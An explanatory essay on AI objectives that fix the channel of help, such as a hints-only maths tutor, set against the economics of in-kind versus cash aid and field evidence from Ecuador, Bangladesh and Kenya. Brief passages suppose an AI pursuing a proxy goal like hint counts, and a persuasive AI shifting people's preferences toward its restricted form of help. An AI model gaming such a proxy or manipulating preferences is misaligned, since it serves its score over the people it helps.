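# AI objectives that fix how people are to be helped, and what the restriction costs

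## What a fixed-means objective is

A fixed-means objective is a goal under which a benefit to people counts only if it reaches them in a prescribed way, called the channel. Governments and charities have long used channels, providing food, housing or medical care when they could have given money, and designers of AI systems now write similar restrictions. The alternative is a free-means objective, a goal of benefiting people in whatever permissible way serves them best.

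A relief agency, for example, is allowed to give only rice, lentils and oil because its donor pays for nothing else. A family with grain at home and a feverish child comes for help. The staff can see that the family needs medicine more than lentils, but they can give only the food.

An AI tutor that may give only hints is in much the same position. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the company's first draft of rules for its models' behaviour, includes an example in which a developer sets up a model as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade student and tells it to offer hints, never the answer or the full solution. The problem is to find the dimensions of a rectangular garden that covers 40 square metres and is 3 metres longer than it is wide. The student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In the reply that OpenAI marks as ideal, the tutor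 suggests working through it together and asks how the student might turn the description into an equation. The tutor could have given the answer, 5 metres by 8, in one more line. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version, still included the example.

### Designer, AI and recipient

Both cases have three parties: a designer who writes the objective, an AI that carries it out, and a recipient who stands to benefit. In aid, the corresponding parties are the donor, the agency and the household. With commercial AI, several parties may share the designer's role. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within whatever room remains. The student, as a user, therefore has some say, but under the 2024 draft the developer's instruction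 prevails if it conflicts with the student's.

The donor's rule binds only the agency, and the developer's rule binds only the tutor. The family is still free to eat what it likes, and the student is still free to look up the solution. But each rule limits what the recipient can get from the AI to what some permitted action would produce.

A sack of rice gives a family more options than no aid at all, but it may give them fewer than the same sum in cash. Currie and Gahvari model this in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (2008) with a household that divides its income between one good, such as food, and everything else. Cash lets the household buy more of either. Free food lets it eat more, but it still can't spend more on everything else than its own income allows.

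A restriction is binding if it changes what the recipient ends up with, compared with a free choice of equal cost. A family given rice instead of its cost in cash loses out only if it would have bought less rice than it was given. Otherwise, it can spend the money it saves on something else, such as medicine. A loss lowers the aid's cash-equivalent value, which is the amount of money that would leave the recipient as well off as the aid does. If a parcel costs $30 but the family would be just as happy with $20 in cash, the parcel's cash-equivalent value is $20.

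An exit option, a way for the recipient to leave the channel and still get help, limits the damage. The student, for example, may have a teacher to ask. Resale can also limit the damage for the family. Currie and Gahvari point out that aid in goods is effectively cash if people can freely sell what they receive.

### Three objectives that look alike

"Give only hints" can stand for three different objectives, and a designer who does not specify which one may get one they did not intend. Let *a* be a course of action open to the AI and *W(a)* the total gain in the recipient's welfare from it. Let *W_c(a)* be the part of that gain that comes through the channel *c*, and *Q_c(a)* the amount of channel use, such as the number of hints or tonnes of rice.

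- An action restriction forbids or limits some actions without changing what counts as a benefit. The AI does as much good as it can by the means that remain: maximise *W(a)*, with *a* outside the forbidden set *F*.
- A fixed-means objective changes what counts. Welfare that arrives by another route adds nothing: maximise *W_c(a)*.
- A proxy goal drops welfare and rewards use of the channel itself: maximise *Q_c(a)*.

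This example uses invented numbers to show the difference. Suppose the student missed the lesson on equations and has been stuck for an hour, and the tutor has four options.

| What the tutor does | Total gain, *W* | Gain through hints, *W_c* | Hints given, *Q_c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out the solution | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends the student to a teacher who is free to explain | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives one well-chosen hint | 5 | 5 | 1 |
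| Gives twelve tiny hints | 3 | 3 | 12 |

A tutor with no restriction writes out the solution. If the designer forbids only that, the tutor sends the student to the teacher, which leaves the student one point worse off. Under the fixed-means objective, the tutor gives the single hint because the objective gives no credit for the teacher's explanation, and the student is four points worse off than with no restriction. Under the proxy goal, the tutor gives the student twelve hints.

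An assessor can't use OpenAI's garden example to tell the three objectives apart, because a tutor pursuing any of them might have given the approved reply. The assessor has to construct cases where the objectives would lead to different replies. In one such case, the student could get better help outside the channel and no rule forbids the tutor from pointing to it. In another, the student already understands and a further hint would do no good.

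The rule on scope in the 2025 Model Spec is a clear example of an action restriction. Before an AI agent takes on a task such as booking a trip, it and the user agree on which tools it may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop. The agent must then keep to that scope even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. But if a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the agent should report this and ask for approval. This instruction makes sense only if benefits outside the scope still count as benefits. Under a fixed-means objective they would not count, so the agent would have nothing to report.

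The most common mistake in restricting an AI's actions is to leave something off the list. A tutor forbidden to solve the garden problem could solve one about a carpet with the same dimensions. OpenAI addresses this by asking its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. A recipe assistant, for example, should turn away a question about sports news even though nobody listed sports as forbidden. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, goes further and asks for good judgment wherever instructions don't cover a case. The opposite mistake is a ban so broad that it rules out the right action in some case the designer didn't foresee.

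A fixed-means objective goes wrong in less obvious ways. The most likely failure is that a designer who wanted only a ban writes a fixed-means objective by accident, and gets an AI with no reason to send anyone elsewhere. The formula also ignores damage outside the channel. A student with no textbook or teacher gains more from each hint, so *W_c* can rise as the student's alternatives disappear. The designer also has to decide whether medicine counts as coming through the channel when a family sells its rice to buy it, and the wording has to make that decision clear.

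People are drawn to proxy goals because hints or sacks are easy to count, whereas welfare is hard to observe. Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, a test of AI tutors, criticises most tutoring benchmarks for rewarding one behaviour throughout, such as never giving the answer away, whether or not it suits the student at that moment.

A designer who cares about hints because they build ability could instead make ability the goal and leave the means open. An empowerment objective does this by aiming to increase what people can do or achieve, without guessing what they want. OpenAI's 2026 revision includes a related value in prose, "human agency", which Newsroom America summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It is one of five values, and OpenAI also asks its models to weigh intentions and wishes.

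### Cash, goods, vouchers and conditions

Welfare economists describe channels more exactly. In *The Form of Transfers*, Gadenne and Singhal (2024) sort aid by whether it restricts what people consume, whether it keeps its real value when prices rise, and whether it adds to the local supply of goods. Conditional cash also fits this scheme.

| Form of aid | What it restricts | Keeps its real value? | Adds to local supply? |
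|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Nothing | No | No |
| Conditional cash | Behaviour, such as sending a child to school | No | No |
| Voucher for a sum of money | Which goods people can buy with it | No | No |
| Voucher for a quantity | Which goods people can buy with it | Yes | No |
| In-kind transfer | The good itself | Yes | Yes |

An in-kind transfer is aid in the form of a particular good or service. Gadenne and Singhal define it more narrowly, requiring that the government also bring the good or service into the community. The aid doesn't have to be free; India's Public Distribution System sells food and fuel below the market price. A voucher is aid that people can spend only on certain goods or at certain shops. They spend it with ordinary sellers, so the voucher itself doesn't bring new goods into the community. If the price of rice doubles, a $10 voucher buys half as much, while a voucher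 for 10 kilos still buys 10 kilos. A conditional transfer is aid that people receive only if they do something, but they can usually spend it as they like.

These categories overlap in practice. A very restrictive voucher works much like a sack of food, and a government could index cash to prices so that it keeps its value. Gadenne and Singhal therefore advise judging a programme by its characteristics, not its label. The same advice applies to AI objectives. A hints-only tutor resembles an in-kind transfer. A credit that a student can spend on hints, worked examples or practice tests is closer to a voucher, and a tutor that releases the solution after three honest attempts makes a conditional transfer.

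### Paternalism

The most common reason for fixing the channel is that doing so is better for the recipient. Philosophers discuss this as paternalism, usually starting from Gerald Dworkin's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*. On his account, someone acts paternalistically towards another person when the act interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only motive is a belief that the act will make the person better off or otherwise promote their good.

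The hints-only rule does not clearly fit Dworkin's definition. He counts imposing conditions as interference, and also withholding information a person has a right to, but it is doubtful that a ninth-grader has a right to a worked solution. It is also unclear whether the student consented, because they object tonight but may have signed up in September knowing how the tutor worked.

One of Dworkin's puzzle cases has the same three-party structure. A father who doesn't trust a child with money leaves it to the child's sibling, with instructions to use it in the child's best interests. The child had no legal claim on the inheritance, and Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty or, on most conceptions, autonomy. A family that receives rice had no claim on the donor's cash either, so many fixed-means gifts may not count as paternalism under a strict reading of Dworkin's conditions.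 For judging an objective, it is more useful to define paternalism loosely, as limiting or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. This definition covers gifts with conditions attached, and also mild steering such as a warning label, which Dworkin thinks does not interfere with anyone's liberty.

Dworkin separates weak paternalism, which corrects the means people choose when those means would defeat their own ends, from strong paternalism, which overrides the ends. Forcing a driver who values safety above convenience to wear a seatbelt is weak paternalism. Forcing a motorcyclist to wear a helmet is strong paternalism if they really do prefer the wind in their hair. A hints-only rule can be either, depending on the student. It corrects the means of a student who wants to pass algebra and believes that copying solutions will do it. But it overrides the end of a student who wants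 the homework finished and has no interest in algebra, so it needs a different defence in that case.

Soft paternalism, a milder view, holds that interference is justified only to find out whether a person is choosing knowingly and voluntarily. A tutor built on this view might ask once whether the student would prefer a hint, then give the solution if the student still wants it.

Economists sometimes use the term paternalism for another motive as well. In one model that Currie and Gahvari review, taxpayers gain satisfaction from seeing the poor consume particular goods, and aid in kind serves that preference. Dworkin would not count this as paternalism, because the motive is the donor's satisfaction. An assessor should treat it separately, since evidence that recipients do better under the restriction would neither support nor refute a case based on donors' satisfaction.

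### Where the comparison with aid is weak

In both aid and AI, a designer limits how an intermediary may help, and recipients may lose compared with a free choice. Many of the reasons carry over, and aid has the advantage of measured results. One small difficulty is that a worked solution takes a language model hardly more computation than a hint, so "a free choice of equal cost" needs another measure, perhaps the student's time. Three other differences are more serious.

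A standard food parcel constrains some households and not others, depending on what each would have bought. An AI can tailor its help, as when a tutor aims every hint at one student's particular error. Tailoring should reduce the benefit lost to the restriction. It also weakens the case for a uniform rule, because an AI that can tell which students are badly stuck could make exceptions for them.

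Estimates of cash-equivalent value take the recipient's wants as given, but an AI can also influence those wants. The assumption is not perfectly safe even with food, since Gadenne and Singhal report that households in Ecuador tended to prefer whichever form of aid they already received. A persuasive AI could shift preferences much further. An earlier version of Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002) describes manipulation as distorting how people reach decisions, form preferences and select goals, as opposed to interfering with the choices themselves. If an AI talks people into liking the form of help it is restricted to, the measured cost of the restriction falls and may mean very little. The extreme case is the superintelligence in the story *Friendship is Optimal*, which must satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies".

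The AI may also be mistaken about its goal. Aid agencies waste and misdirect supplies, but their staff know what food is for. OpenAI's 2024 post notes that its models learn from data and are not explicitly programmed, so a designer can specify *W_c* and get a system that pursues *Q_c*. This gives AI designers a reason for restrictions that donors seldom need. The rule on agreed scope protects users from the AI's misunderstandings, whether or not the users choose well.

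### Questions for an assessor

The order matters here. There is little point in pricing a restriction before knowing whether help from outside the channel counts.

1. Who are the designer, the AI and the recipient, and does anyone else, such as a parent or a taxpayer, have a stake?
2. Does the wording express an action restriction, a fixed-means objective or a proxy goal?
3. What exactly is the channel, and when does a benefit count as having come through it?
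4. For which recipients does the restriction bind?
5. How much do those recipients lose, compared with a free choice of equal cost?
6. Is the reason to correct people's means, to override their ends, to satisfy someone else or to guard against the AI's errors, and what evidence supports it?
7. How could a more capable AI score well on the objective while serving the recipient badly?
8. Would an exit option or a looser channel serve the same reason at a lower cost?

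## Calculating what the restriction costs

The cost of a restriction to a recipient is what the help cost to provide minus its cash-equivalent value. Economists usually start from the argument that this cost can be zero but never negative, because a well-informed recipient can't be worse off with cash than with a good of equal cost that they cannot resell.

Suppose a household has 100 of its own money and lives in a town where food and everything else cost 1 a unit. We can compare giving it 20 units of free food with giving it 20 in cash.

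1. With the free food, the household ends up with at least 20 units of food, because it can't sell any. It ends up with at most 100 units of everything else, because it has only 100 to spend.
2. With the cash, it can have any mixture that adds up to 120 or less.
3. Every mixture open to it with the free food also adds up to 120 or less, so it could buy that same mixture with the cash.
4. Whatever it would have chosen with the food, it can therefore still choose with the cash. If it chooses something else, it does so because it likes that better.

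The cash adds only the mixtures with fewer than 20 units of food, so the restriction affects only households that would have picked one of those.

The proof assumes the household can top up, buying more food beyond the free 20 units. Some aid doesn't allow that. Currie and Gahvari give the example of free housing of a fixed size, where a family that wants something larger has to give up the free home. In that case everyone does better with cash, except a family that would have rented exactly that size anyway.

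### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because it assumes a lot. Finkelstein's *Redistribution* (2024), a set of lecture slides by the MIT economist Amy Finkelstein, lists the usual reasons for giving goods anyway, and most of them deny one of these assumptions:

- The recipient knows best. Step 4 treats a choice as proof of what is good for the person choosing. That fails if people misjudge their options or lack self-control, or if parents choose badly for their children.
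- Prices stay fixed. Cash for a whole village can push up the price of food, while lorryloads of free food can push it down.
- Nobody else has a stake. In Currie and Gahvari's numerical example of taxpayers who care what the poor consume, the best policy gives each poor household 125 units of one good, though with 125 in cash the household would have consumed only 112.5. By the method used below, that costs the household about 1.4.
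- Delivery costs the same either way. Finkelstein expects goods to cost more to administer, which would strengthen the case for cash.
- Cash can buy the same thing at the same price. This often fails for insurance, because the people keenest to buy it tend to be the ones who will claim most.
- The form of aid doesn't change who claims it or how people behave beforehand. Anyone might pretend to be poor for cash, but fewer would do so for a cramped flat. And people who expect a rescue may not bother to insure themselves.

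### A household with 100 to spend

To measure the loss in money, suppose the household's wellbeing is food^0.3 × other^0.7. If it can choose freely, the household spends 30% of its budget on food, and its wellbeing is 0.5429 times its budget. Dividing any level of wellbeing by 0.5429 therefore gives the budget the household would need to reach that level with a free choice.

Receiving 20 in food instead of 20 in cash leaves this household no worse off. With 120 in cash, it would buy 36 units of food and 84 of everything else. With 20 units of free food, it buys 16 more and still has 84 to spend on everything else.

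Food that costs 50 is slightly more than the household would choose to buy. With 150 in cash it would choose 45 units of food and 105 of other things, but the free food leaves it with 50 and 100. Its wellbeing is then 50^0.3 × 100^0.7, or 81.23. Dividing by 0.5429 converts this to 149.6 in money, so the food is worth 49.6 to the household. With food that costs 100, the household has 100 units of each and a wellbeing of 100, equivalent to 184.2 in money, so the food is worth 84.2 to it.

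The table repeats the calculation for a neighbour with the same income but less interest in food, with exponents of 0.1 for food and 0.9 for everything else.

| Cost of the free food | Worth to the household (food exponent 0.3) | Worth to the neighbour (food exponent 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 17.8 |
| 50 | 49.6 | 29.1 |
| 100 | 84.2 | 38.4 |
| 10,000 | 633 | 119 |

Restricting help to one channel can affect people very unequally. Food that cost 100 is worth 84 to one household and 38 to another, and a third household that would spend half its money on food would lose nothing. An evaluator who reported only the average would miss most of this variation.

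The table also shows that a channel can do no harm when help is small but cause a large loss when help is large. Once the household receives about 43 units of free food, it stops buying its own, and its spending on everything else stays at 100 however much more food it receives. Going from 100 to 10,000 units multiplies the cost by 100 but the value by only about 7.5. A pilot that gave this household 20 units would show no loss, so its result couldn't be used to predict the loss at 10,000.

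The formula probably overstates the value of the largest gift, since it treats the ten-thousandth unit of food as still slightly useful. It also measures everything by the household's own preferences. If the designer's goal is instead that people eat a certain amount, giving food works better than giving cash. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) makes this point in a model of an economy with AI automation, where direct provision is the cheapest way to guarantee a minimum level of consumption. Here, 100 units of free food ensure that the household has 100 units. The household would need 233 in cash to buy that much by choice, and the neighbour would need 900.

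### The shadow price

Few AI objectives include a household budget, so a designer needs a more general measure. The shadow price of a restriction is the gain from loosening it by one unit. Let *V(k)* be the greatest total welfare gain the AI can achieve when the restriction is set at level *k*, where a higher *k* is looser. The shadow price is then *V(k + 1) − V(k)*, which is zero if the restriction isn't binding.

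For the household, loosening the restriction by one unit means letting it swap one unit of free food for 1 in cash. The swap is worth nothing when the household has 20 units of food, about 0.14 when it has 50, about 0.73 when it has 100, and about 5.1 when it has 10,000. The last figure is above 1 because the household then has a huge amount of food and very little else, so one more unit of anything else helps it as much as 5.1 in cash would help a household with a free choice.

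Shadow prices also add up to the total loss. A household with 100 units of free food would want to make 40 such swaps. The gain from each swap falls from 0.73 towards zero, and the gains total 15.8, which is the difference between the food's cost of 100 and its value of 84.2.

The same calculation works for the stuck student, who gains 5 points from the single hint, 8 from the teacher and 9 from a written solution. If the designer of a fixed-means objective starts to count what the student learns from the teacher, the tutor sends the student to the teacher and the gain rises from 5 to 8. Leaving the teacher out of the objective therefore lowered the student's gain by 3 points. Counting written solutions as well would add 1 more.

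The designer has to do this sum with the student's total gain, *W*, and not the tutor's score, *W_c*. *W_c* falls from 5 to 0 when the tutor makes the referral, even though the referral helps the student.

Testing only a small loosening can also mislead the designer. Suppose the designer gives partial credit for help outside the channel, raising it gradually from 10% of its worth. The tutor keeps giving the hint until the credit passes about 56%, because until then even the full solution scores below 5. Then it switches to the solution, and the student's gain jumps from 5 to 9. A designer who tested credit of only 10% or 20% would measure a shadow price of zero and might conclude that the restriction doesn't reduce the student's gain. At least one large loosening is worth testing as well.

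### Why the loss stays hidden

Ordinary records don't measure this loss. A relief agency's accounts show what it paid for rice and how many sacks it delivered, and a tutor's logs show how many hints it gave. Neither shows what the help was worth, because that depends on what the recipient would have done with a free choice.

Governments have the same problem. *The Value of Medicaid* (Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer, 2019) points out that the US Congressional Budget Office has valued public health insurance at what the government spends per recipient, which treats a benefit as always worth exactly what it cost.

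Comparing recipients before and after doesn't reveal the loss either. The household with 10,000 units of food is much better off than it was with none, so the aid would look like a great success compared with no aid. To find the loss, researchers have to compare the aid with other ways of spending the same money. Field trials do this by giving some people food and others cash. Researchers can also ask recipients what a benefit is worth to them, or infer it from how they live.

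### What students thought their presents were worth

*The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (Waldfogel, 1993) estimates the deadweight loss from gift-giving, which is the value that disappears without anyone else gaining it. Presents are a convenient test because the giver chooses the good and the recipient has to accept the choice.

In January 1993, 86 economics students at Yale estimated that family and friends had paid an average of $438 for all their holiday presents. Leaving sentimental value aside, the students would have paid only $313 for the same things. In a second survey that March, students gave the amount of cash that would have been just as good as each present. The 58 who gave usable answers put the average total cost at $509 and the value at $462. People tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel treats the two results as bounds and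 puts the loss at between a tenth and a third of what the presents cost.

The loss depended on who chose the gift. Excluding cash gifts, students got 63 cents of value per dollar spent by grandparents and 64 cents from aunts and uncles, compared with about 86 cents from parents and siblings. The figure for friends was 99 cents, but it is based on only 31 gifts, two of which students valued at more than three times their price. Grandparents seem to have been somewhat aware of the problem, since 42% of their gifts were cash or gift certificates, compared with 11.5% of gifts overall.

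Knowing the recipient helps, so it is useful for an AI to be able to learn about the person it is helping. But parents, who know their children well and could choose anything in the shops, still lost about 14 cents of value per dollar spent. An AI confined to one channel has fewer ways to use what it knows than they had.

The survey has weaknesses. The students guessed the prices, and the family incomes they reported averaged $143,000, though Waldfogel found that the loss didn't vary with income. The survey may also overstate the loss, because people may get less than a dollar's worth from a dollar they spend on themselves. Waldfogel (2004), in *Does Consumer Irrationality Trump Consumer Sovereignty?*, found that people's own purchases produced 10% to 18% more value per dollar than gifts did. This supports the claim that there is a loss, but suggests that it is nearer the bottom of the original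 range.

Critics object most to Waldfogel leaving out sentiment. The Wall Street Journal's *What Economists Fail to See in the Act of Gift-Giving* (2016) describes a study that followed presents and people's own purchases for 45 days around Christmas 2012. The happiness people got from their purchases declined over time, but the happiness they got from presents did not. Waldfogel accepts that giving may also please the giver, which the surveys don't measure. PBS's *The Economic Waste of Christmas Giving* reports that many prominent economists in a University of Chicago survey rejected his conclusion.

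These are good objections to the claim that Christmas is wasteful, but they matter less for food parcels and maths hints, which people seldom value for the thought behind them. Although the percentages don't apply to such cases, the surveys show that well-meaning givers can waste a noticeable share of what they spend without knowing it.

Waldfogel cites 1977 simulations of government aid by Smolensky and colleagues, which found no loss from food stamps or rent supplements, the forms of aid closest to cash. Losses from public housing and public health insurance ranged from 5% to 24% if people swap fairly readily between goods, and from 9% to 39% if they swap less readily. The household example above assumes people swap fairly readily, so its losses would be larger for people who find food a poor substitute for other things.

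### What Medicaid is worth to its recipients

Health insurance is harder to value, because recipients of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, don't buy it in a market. In 2008 more people in Oregon wanted Medicaid than the state had places for, so it drew 30,000 names from a waiting list of 75,000 and let those people apply. Because chance decided who could apply, Finkelstein and colleagues could use the lottery to estimate the effects of Medicaid itself after about a year.

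People with Medicaid used about $3,600 of care a year, and the study assumes they paid none of it themselves. Comparable people without it used $2,721 of care but paid only $569. Hospitals and others covered the remaining $2,152. Medicaid relieved them of that cost, so about 60% of the government's spending benefited someone other than the patient. The net cost of helping the patient was $1,448, the sum of $879 of extra care and the $569 that the patient no longer had to pay.

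The researchers then estimated in three ways how much other consumption a recipient would give up to have Medicaid. This amount is close to Medicaid's cash-equivalent value.

| How they estimated the value | Value per year | Per dollar of net cost | Per dollar of government spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up the effects on health and consumption | $1,675 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| Assuming people choose care sensibly, with consumption worked out from medical bills | $1,421 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
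| Assuming people choose care sensibly, with consumption from a national survey | $793 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The two lower estimates use a shadow price, which is the gain to a patient if Medicaid covered slightly more of each bill. The patient would save a little on the care they already use, and the saving would matter most when bills had left them short of money. The researchers calculate this gain for someone with no cover and someone with full cover, then average the two. They acknowledge that the average can miss large gains at levels of cover in between, such as from an operation that a patient can afford only once Medicaid covers 40% of the price. The tutor example has the same problem.

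On all three estimates, recipients would rather go without Medicaid than pay what the government spends on it. Most of that money never reached them, though, so most of the gap isn't a cost of receiving insurance instead of cash. It is fairer to compare Medicaid's value to recipients with its net cost, and the estimates then range from a loss of 45 cents on the dollar to a gain of 16 cents. Patients use some free care that they value at less than it costs, which lowers the figure. Protection against large bills raises it, and patients may be unable to buy that protection at a fair price. If they can't, the proof that cash is never worse doesn't apply, and the question can only be settled by measurement, which these estimates are too far apart to do. Even the fairer comparison is partly hypothetical, because the researchers know of no clear way to provide Medicaid without also relieving the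 hospitals.

The main objection is to the value placed on health. Writing in The American Prospect in 2015, Jost, Gardner and Pollack criticised an earlier draft for valuing an extra year of life at $25,000, when health researchers typically use well over $100,000. The final version uses an even lower figure, $5,000 for a year in full health, on the grounds that poor people have little other consumption to give up. This choice greatly affects the highest estimate. Medicaid improved health by the equivalent of 0.05 of a healthy year, which at $100,000 a year would be worth $5,000, more than the programme's entire cost. The two lower estimates don't put a price on health, so the objection doesn't directly apply to them.

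Much of the disagreement is about whose valuation should count. Jost, Gardner and Pollack accept that many poor people might prefer $4,000 in cash to $4,000 of Medicaid, but they think a community has its own reasons to make sure sick people get treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues also say that society may value Medicaid far more than its recipients can afford to, by a factor of nearly 20 on one assumption and 2.5 on another. That factor reflects how much an extra dollar matters to a poor person, so it would apply equally to cash for the same people. It supports helping them but doesn't favour either form of help.

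The results also depend on other assumptions. If people dislike risk more strongly than the researchers assumed, the highest estimate rises from 1.2 to 2.8 times net cost. The lottery covered adults who had put their names down for insurance, and it can't show what Medicaid is worth to children or disabled people. Its effect on deaths was not statistically significant. Later work by Wyse and Meyer found that Medicaid saves lives, but the number is very uncertain. Reason's *Debunking the 100,000 Medicaid Deaths Myth* (2025) applied their range to 16 million people losing health insurance and got about 3,000 to 37,000 deaths.

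The value of Medicaid also depends on the exit option, because the same insurance is worth more when going without it is worse. Uninsured patients in Oregon paid only about a fifth of their medical costs. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that if these patients had faced the full cost, Medicaid would have been worth between $2,749 and $3,875 a year to them, compared with $1,675 and $1,421 by the same methods.

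## What happened when aid came as food, vouchers or cash

Aid agencies have often given similar households food, vouchers or cash of about the same value and compared the results. Leight and Gentilini (2025), in *Cash, Food, and Vouchers*, review two decades of these comparisons for the International Food Policy Research Institute. They find few meaningful differences in consumption, food security, assets or diet quality between people who received food and those who received cash. Cash generally cost less to deliver, so they consider it more cost-effective wherever markets work reasonably well.

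A restriction can leave recipients worse off even when studies find similar outcomes. Many of the studies mainly measured what people ate, and a household that receives the wrong food can store it, swap it or sell it cheaply until its diet looks much like anyone else's. The loss then appears elsewhere, for example as less money for soap or bus fares.

### When the form of aid changed people's diets

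Some food parcels are too small to restrict what a household consumes. Mexico's national programme gave households less food than they would have eaten anyway, and Leight and Gentilini report that food and cash generally had the same effects on consumption and nutrition there. The household that received 20 units of free food in the earlier example also got less than it would have eaten anyway.

In 2011 the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, gave Colombian refugees and poor Ecuadorians in Ecuador $40 of aid a month for six months, as cash, vouchers or food. *Cash, food, or vouchers?* (Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) compared about 2,100 households. Neighbourhoods were chosen at random to get aid, and each cluster of households within them was randomly assigned one of the three forms. The monthly food parcel held 24 kilos of rice, 8 kilos of lentils,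 4 litres of oil and 8 cans of sardines. Before the programme, the typical household had eaten only about 2 kilos of pulses a month, so the lentils alone were about four times its usual amount. The vouchers could be spent at supermarkets on listed nutritious foods, including fruit, vegetables, meat and eggs.

| | Cash | Voucher | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delivering $40 of aid | $2.99 | $3.27 | $11.46 |
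| Share of the latest transfer used for food | 83% | 99% | 63% |
| Share kept for later | 8% | Almost none | 29% |
| Recipients who wanted all their aid in the form they had | Nearly 80% | About half | About half |

All three forms improved diets. Food increased calories the most, and vouchers increased variety the most. Delivery added about 7% to the cost of the cash, 8% to the vouchers and 29% to the food. Food was therefore the least cost-effective form on every measure, even calories, and vouchers were usually the most cost-effective. A designer who wanted people to eat a varied diet would have had good reason to choose vouchers over cash. Vouchers alone may not have the same effect, though, because everyone in the trial also had to attend nutrition classes.

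Food aid can also make diets more varied than cash does. According to Leight and Gentilini, a food parcel in Niger contained more non-grain food than households would have bought, and it led to more varied diets. Households that received cash mostly used it to buy grain, give to others and deal with debts. In Yemen, cash led to more varied diets, while food provided more calories. A designer can partly predict these differences by comparing a parcel's contents with what people already eat.

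### Goods people did not want

One sign of unwanted aid in the Ecuador table is that households had eaten less than two thirds of their latest food parcel when the researchers asked about it. They had stored most of the rest and given some away, but fewer than 1% reported selling any. They may well have eaten the stored food later, so it wasn't necessarily wasted, but a family can't pay for other things with stored lentils.

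One study covers refugee camps in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, where about 750,000 Rohingya refugees arrived from Myanmar in 2017. They could not legally work outside the camps and received no cash aid. WFP first gave them a fixed parcel of rice, lentils and oil. From 2018 it moved one camp after another to electronic vouchers worth about $9.50 per person a month. Refugees could spend the vouchers on 19 kinds of food in WFP's shops, but not on soap or transport, and any unspent credit expired at the end of the month.

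Carli, Endara and colleagues (2026), in *Food Aid, Trade and Welfare*, use a 2019 survey to compare 1,401 households in parcel camps with 780 in voucher camps. The two groups consumed food of about the same calorie content and value. But the aid they received was quite different from what they ate, as these monthly amounts per person show.

| | Received, parcel camps | Eaten, parcel camps | Received, voucher camps | Eaten, voucher camps |
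|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice (kg) | 10.9 | 12.2 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Lentils (kg) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Oil (litres) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

People in the parcel camps ate less than half of their lentils. They sold or swapped much of the rest and got extra rice. People with vouchers took few lentils and ate them all, but they took more rice than they needed and sold some of it.

The main difference was in non-food spending, which was about 66 taka (less than a dollar) per person a month in the parcel camps and 97 taka in the voucher camps, nearly 50% more. Over half of the extra money went on soap and other personal care, and about a quarter on transport. Because the two groups ate equally well, Carli and colleagues treat the extra spending as the welfare gain from the voucher and put it at about 4% of the voucher's value. That is the gain from loosening the restriction. No group received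 cash, so the study can't measure what the remaining restriction cost.

WFP staggered the rollout rather than randomising it, moving each camp to vouchers when its shop was ready. The researchers assume that this timing had nothing to do with the people living there. The survey didn't record which form of aid each household received, so they had to infer it from the camp. Among household heads in the workforce, 72% in the voucher camps had a job, compared with 64% in the parcel camps. The researchers adjust for this, but the camps may have differed in other ways too. Parcels also came in fixed sizes, so many families got less per person than the voucher was worth. When the researchers limited the parcel group to families of two or four, who got the same value per person as voucher families, the spending gap was still about 35 taka.

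### Losses on resale

Refugees selling rice in Cox's Bazar typically got 28 taka for a kilo that cost 31 taka in the WFP shop, a loss of about 10%. This discount can be used to estimate the shadow price of the restriction. A household that sells some of its rice and keeps the rest must value its last kilo at about 28 taka in cash. If WFP let it take 31 taka instead of that kilo, it would gain about 3 taka. The estimate applies only to households that sell, about a third of those with vouchers.

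Refugees in Kenya's Kalobeyei settlement lost more. WFP sent each refugee $14 a month by phone, but they could spend it only on food in licensed shops because the Kenyan authorities worried that the money might finance terrorism. In June 2019 WFP lifted the food-only rule for 1,050 households in one part of the settlement and kept it for about 7,000 others. Siu, Sterck and Rodgers (2021), in *The Freedom to Choose*, surveyed 896 South Sudanese households five months later. The two groups lived in the same village, had arrived at about the same time and had similar backgrounds. This makes the comparison more convincing than the one in Cox's Bazar, although households were not formally assigned at random.

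In the month before the survey, 69% of households given money they could spend only on food sold food for cash, and 78% swapped food for things such as charcoal and vegetables. Sellers typically got 18% less than the shop price for maize and 38% less for wheat flour.

Such a rule can fail to make people eat more. Suppose a household's only income is 100 in money it can spend only on food, and it would spend 70 on food and 30 on everything else if it could choose freely.

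1. It spends the whole 100 on food, because it has no other option.
2. It keeps food worth 70 and sells the other 30 at a loss of 25%.
3. It has 22.50 to spend on everything else, instead of 30.

With the type of wellbeing formula used earlier, the household eats exactly as much as it would have with cash. The rule makes other goods more expensive, which leads the household to eat more, but the resale loss makes it poorer, which leads it to eat less by the same amount. On that formula, the 100 in food-only money is worth about 92 in cash to the household.

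Siu and colleagues use a similar model, and their results broadly fit it. Lifting the food-only rule had no significant effect on calories, dietary variety or food insecurity. Non-food spending rose by 241 shillings a month, or 25%, and part of the increase went on alcohol, tobacco and meals out. Siu and colleagues also point out that a food-only rule can make people eat less if food and other goods are useful mainly in combination. Maize is a plausible example, since it is of little use to a family that can't pay to have it ground or buy fuel to cook it.

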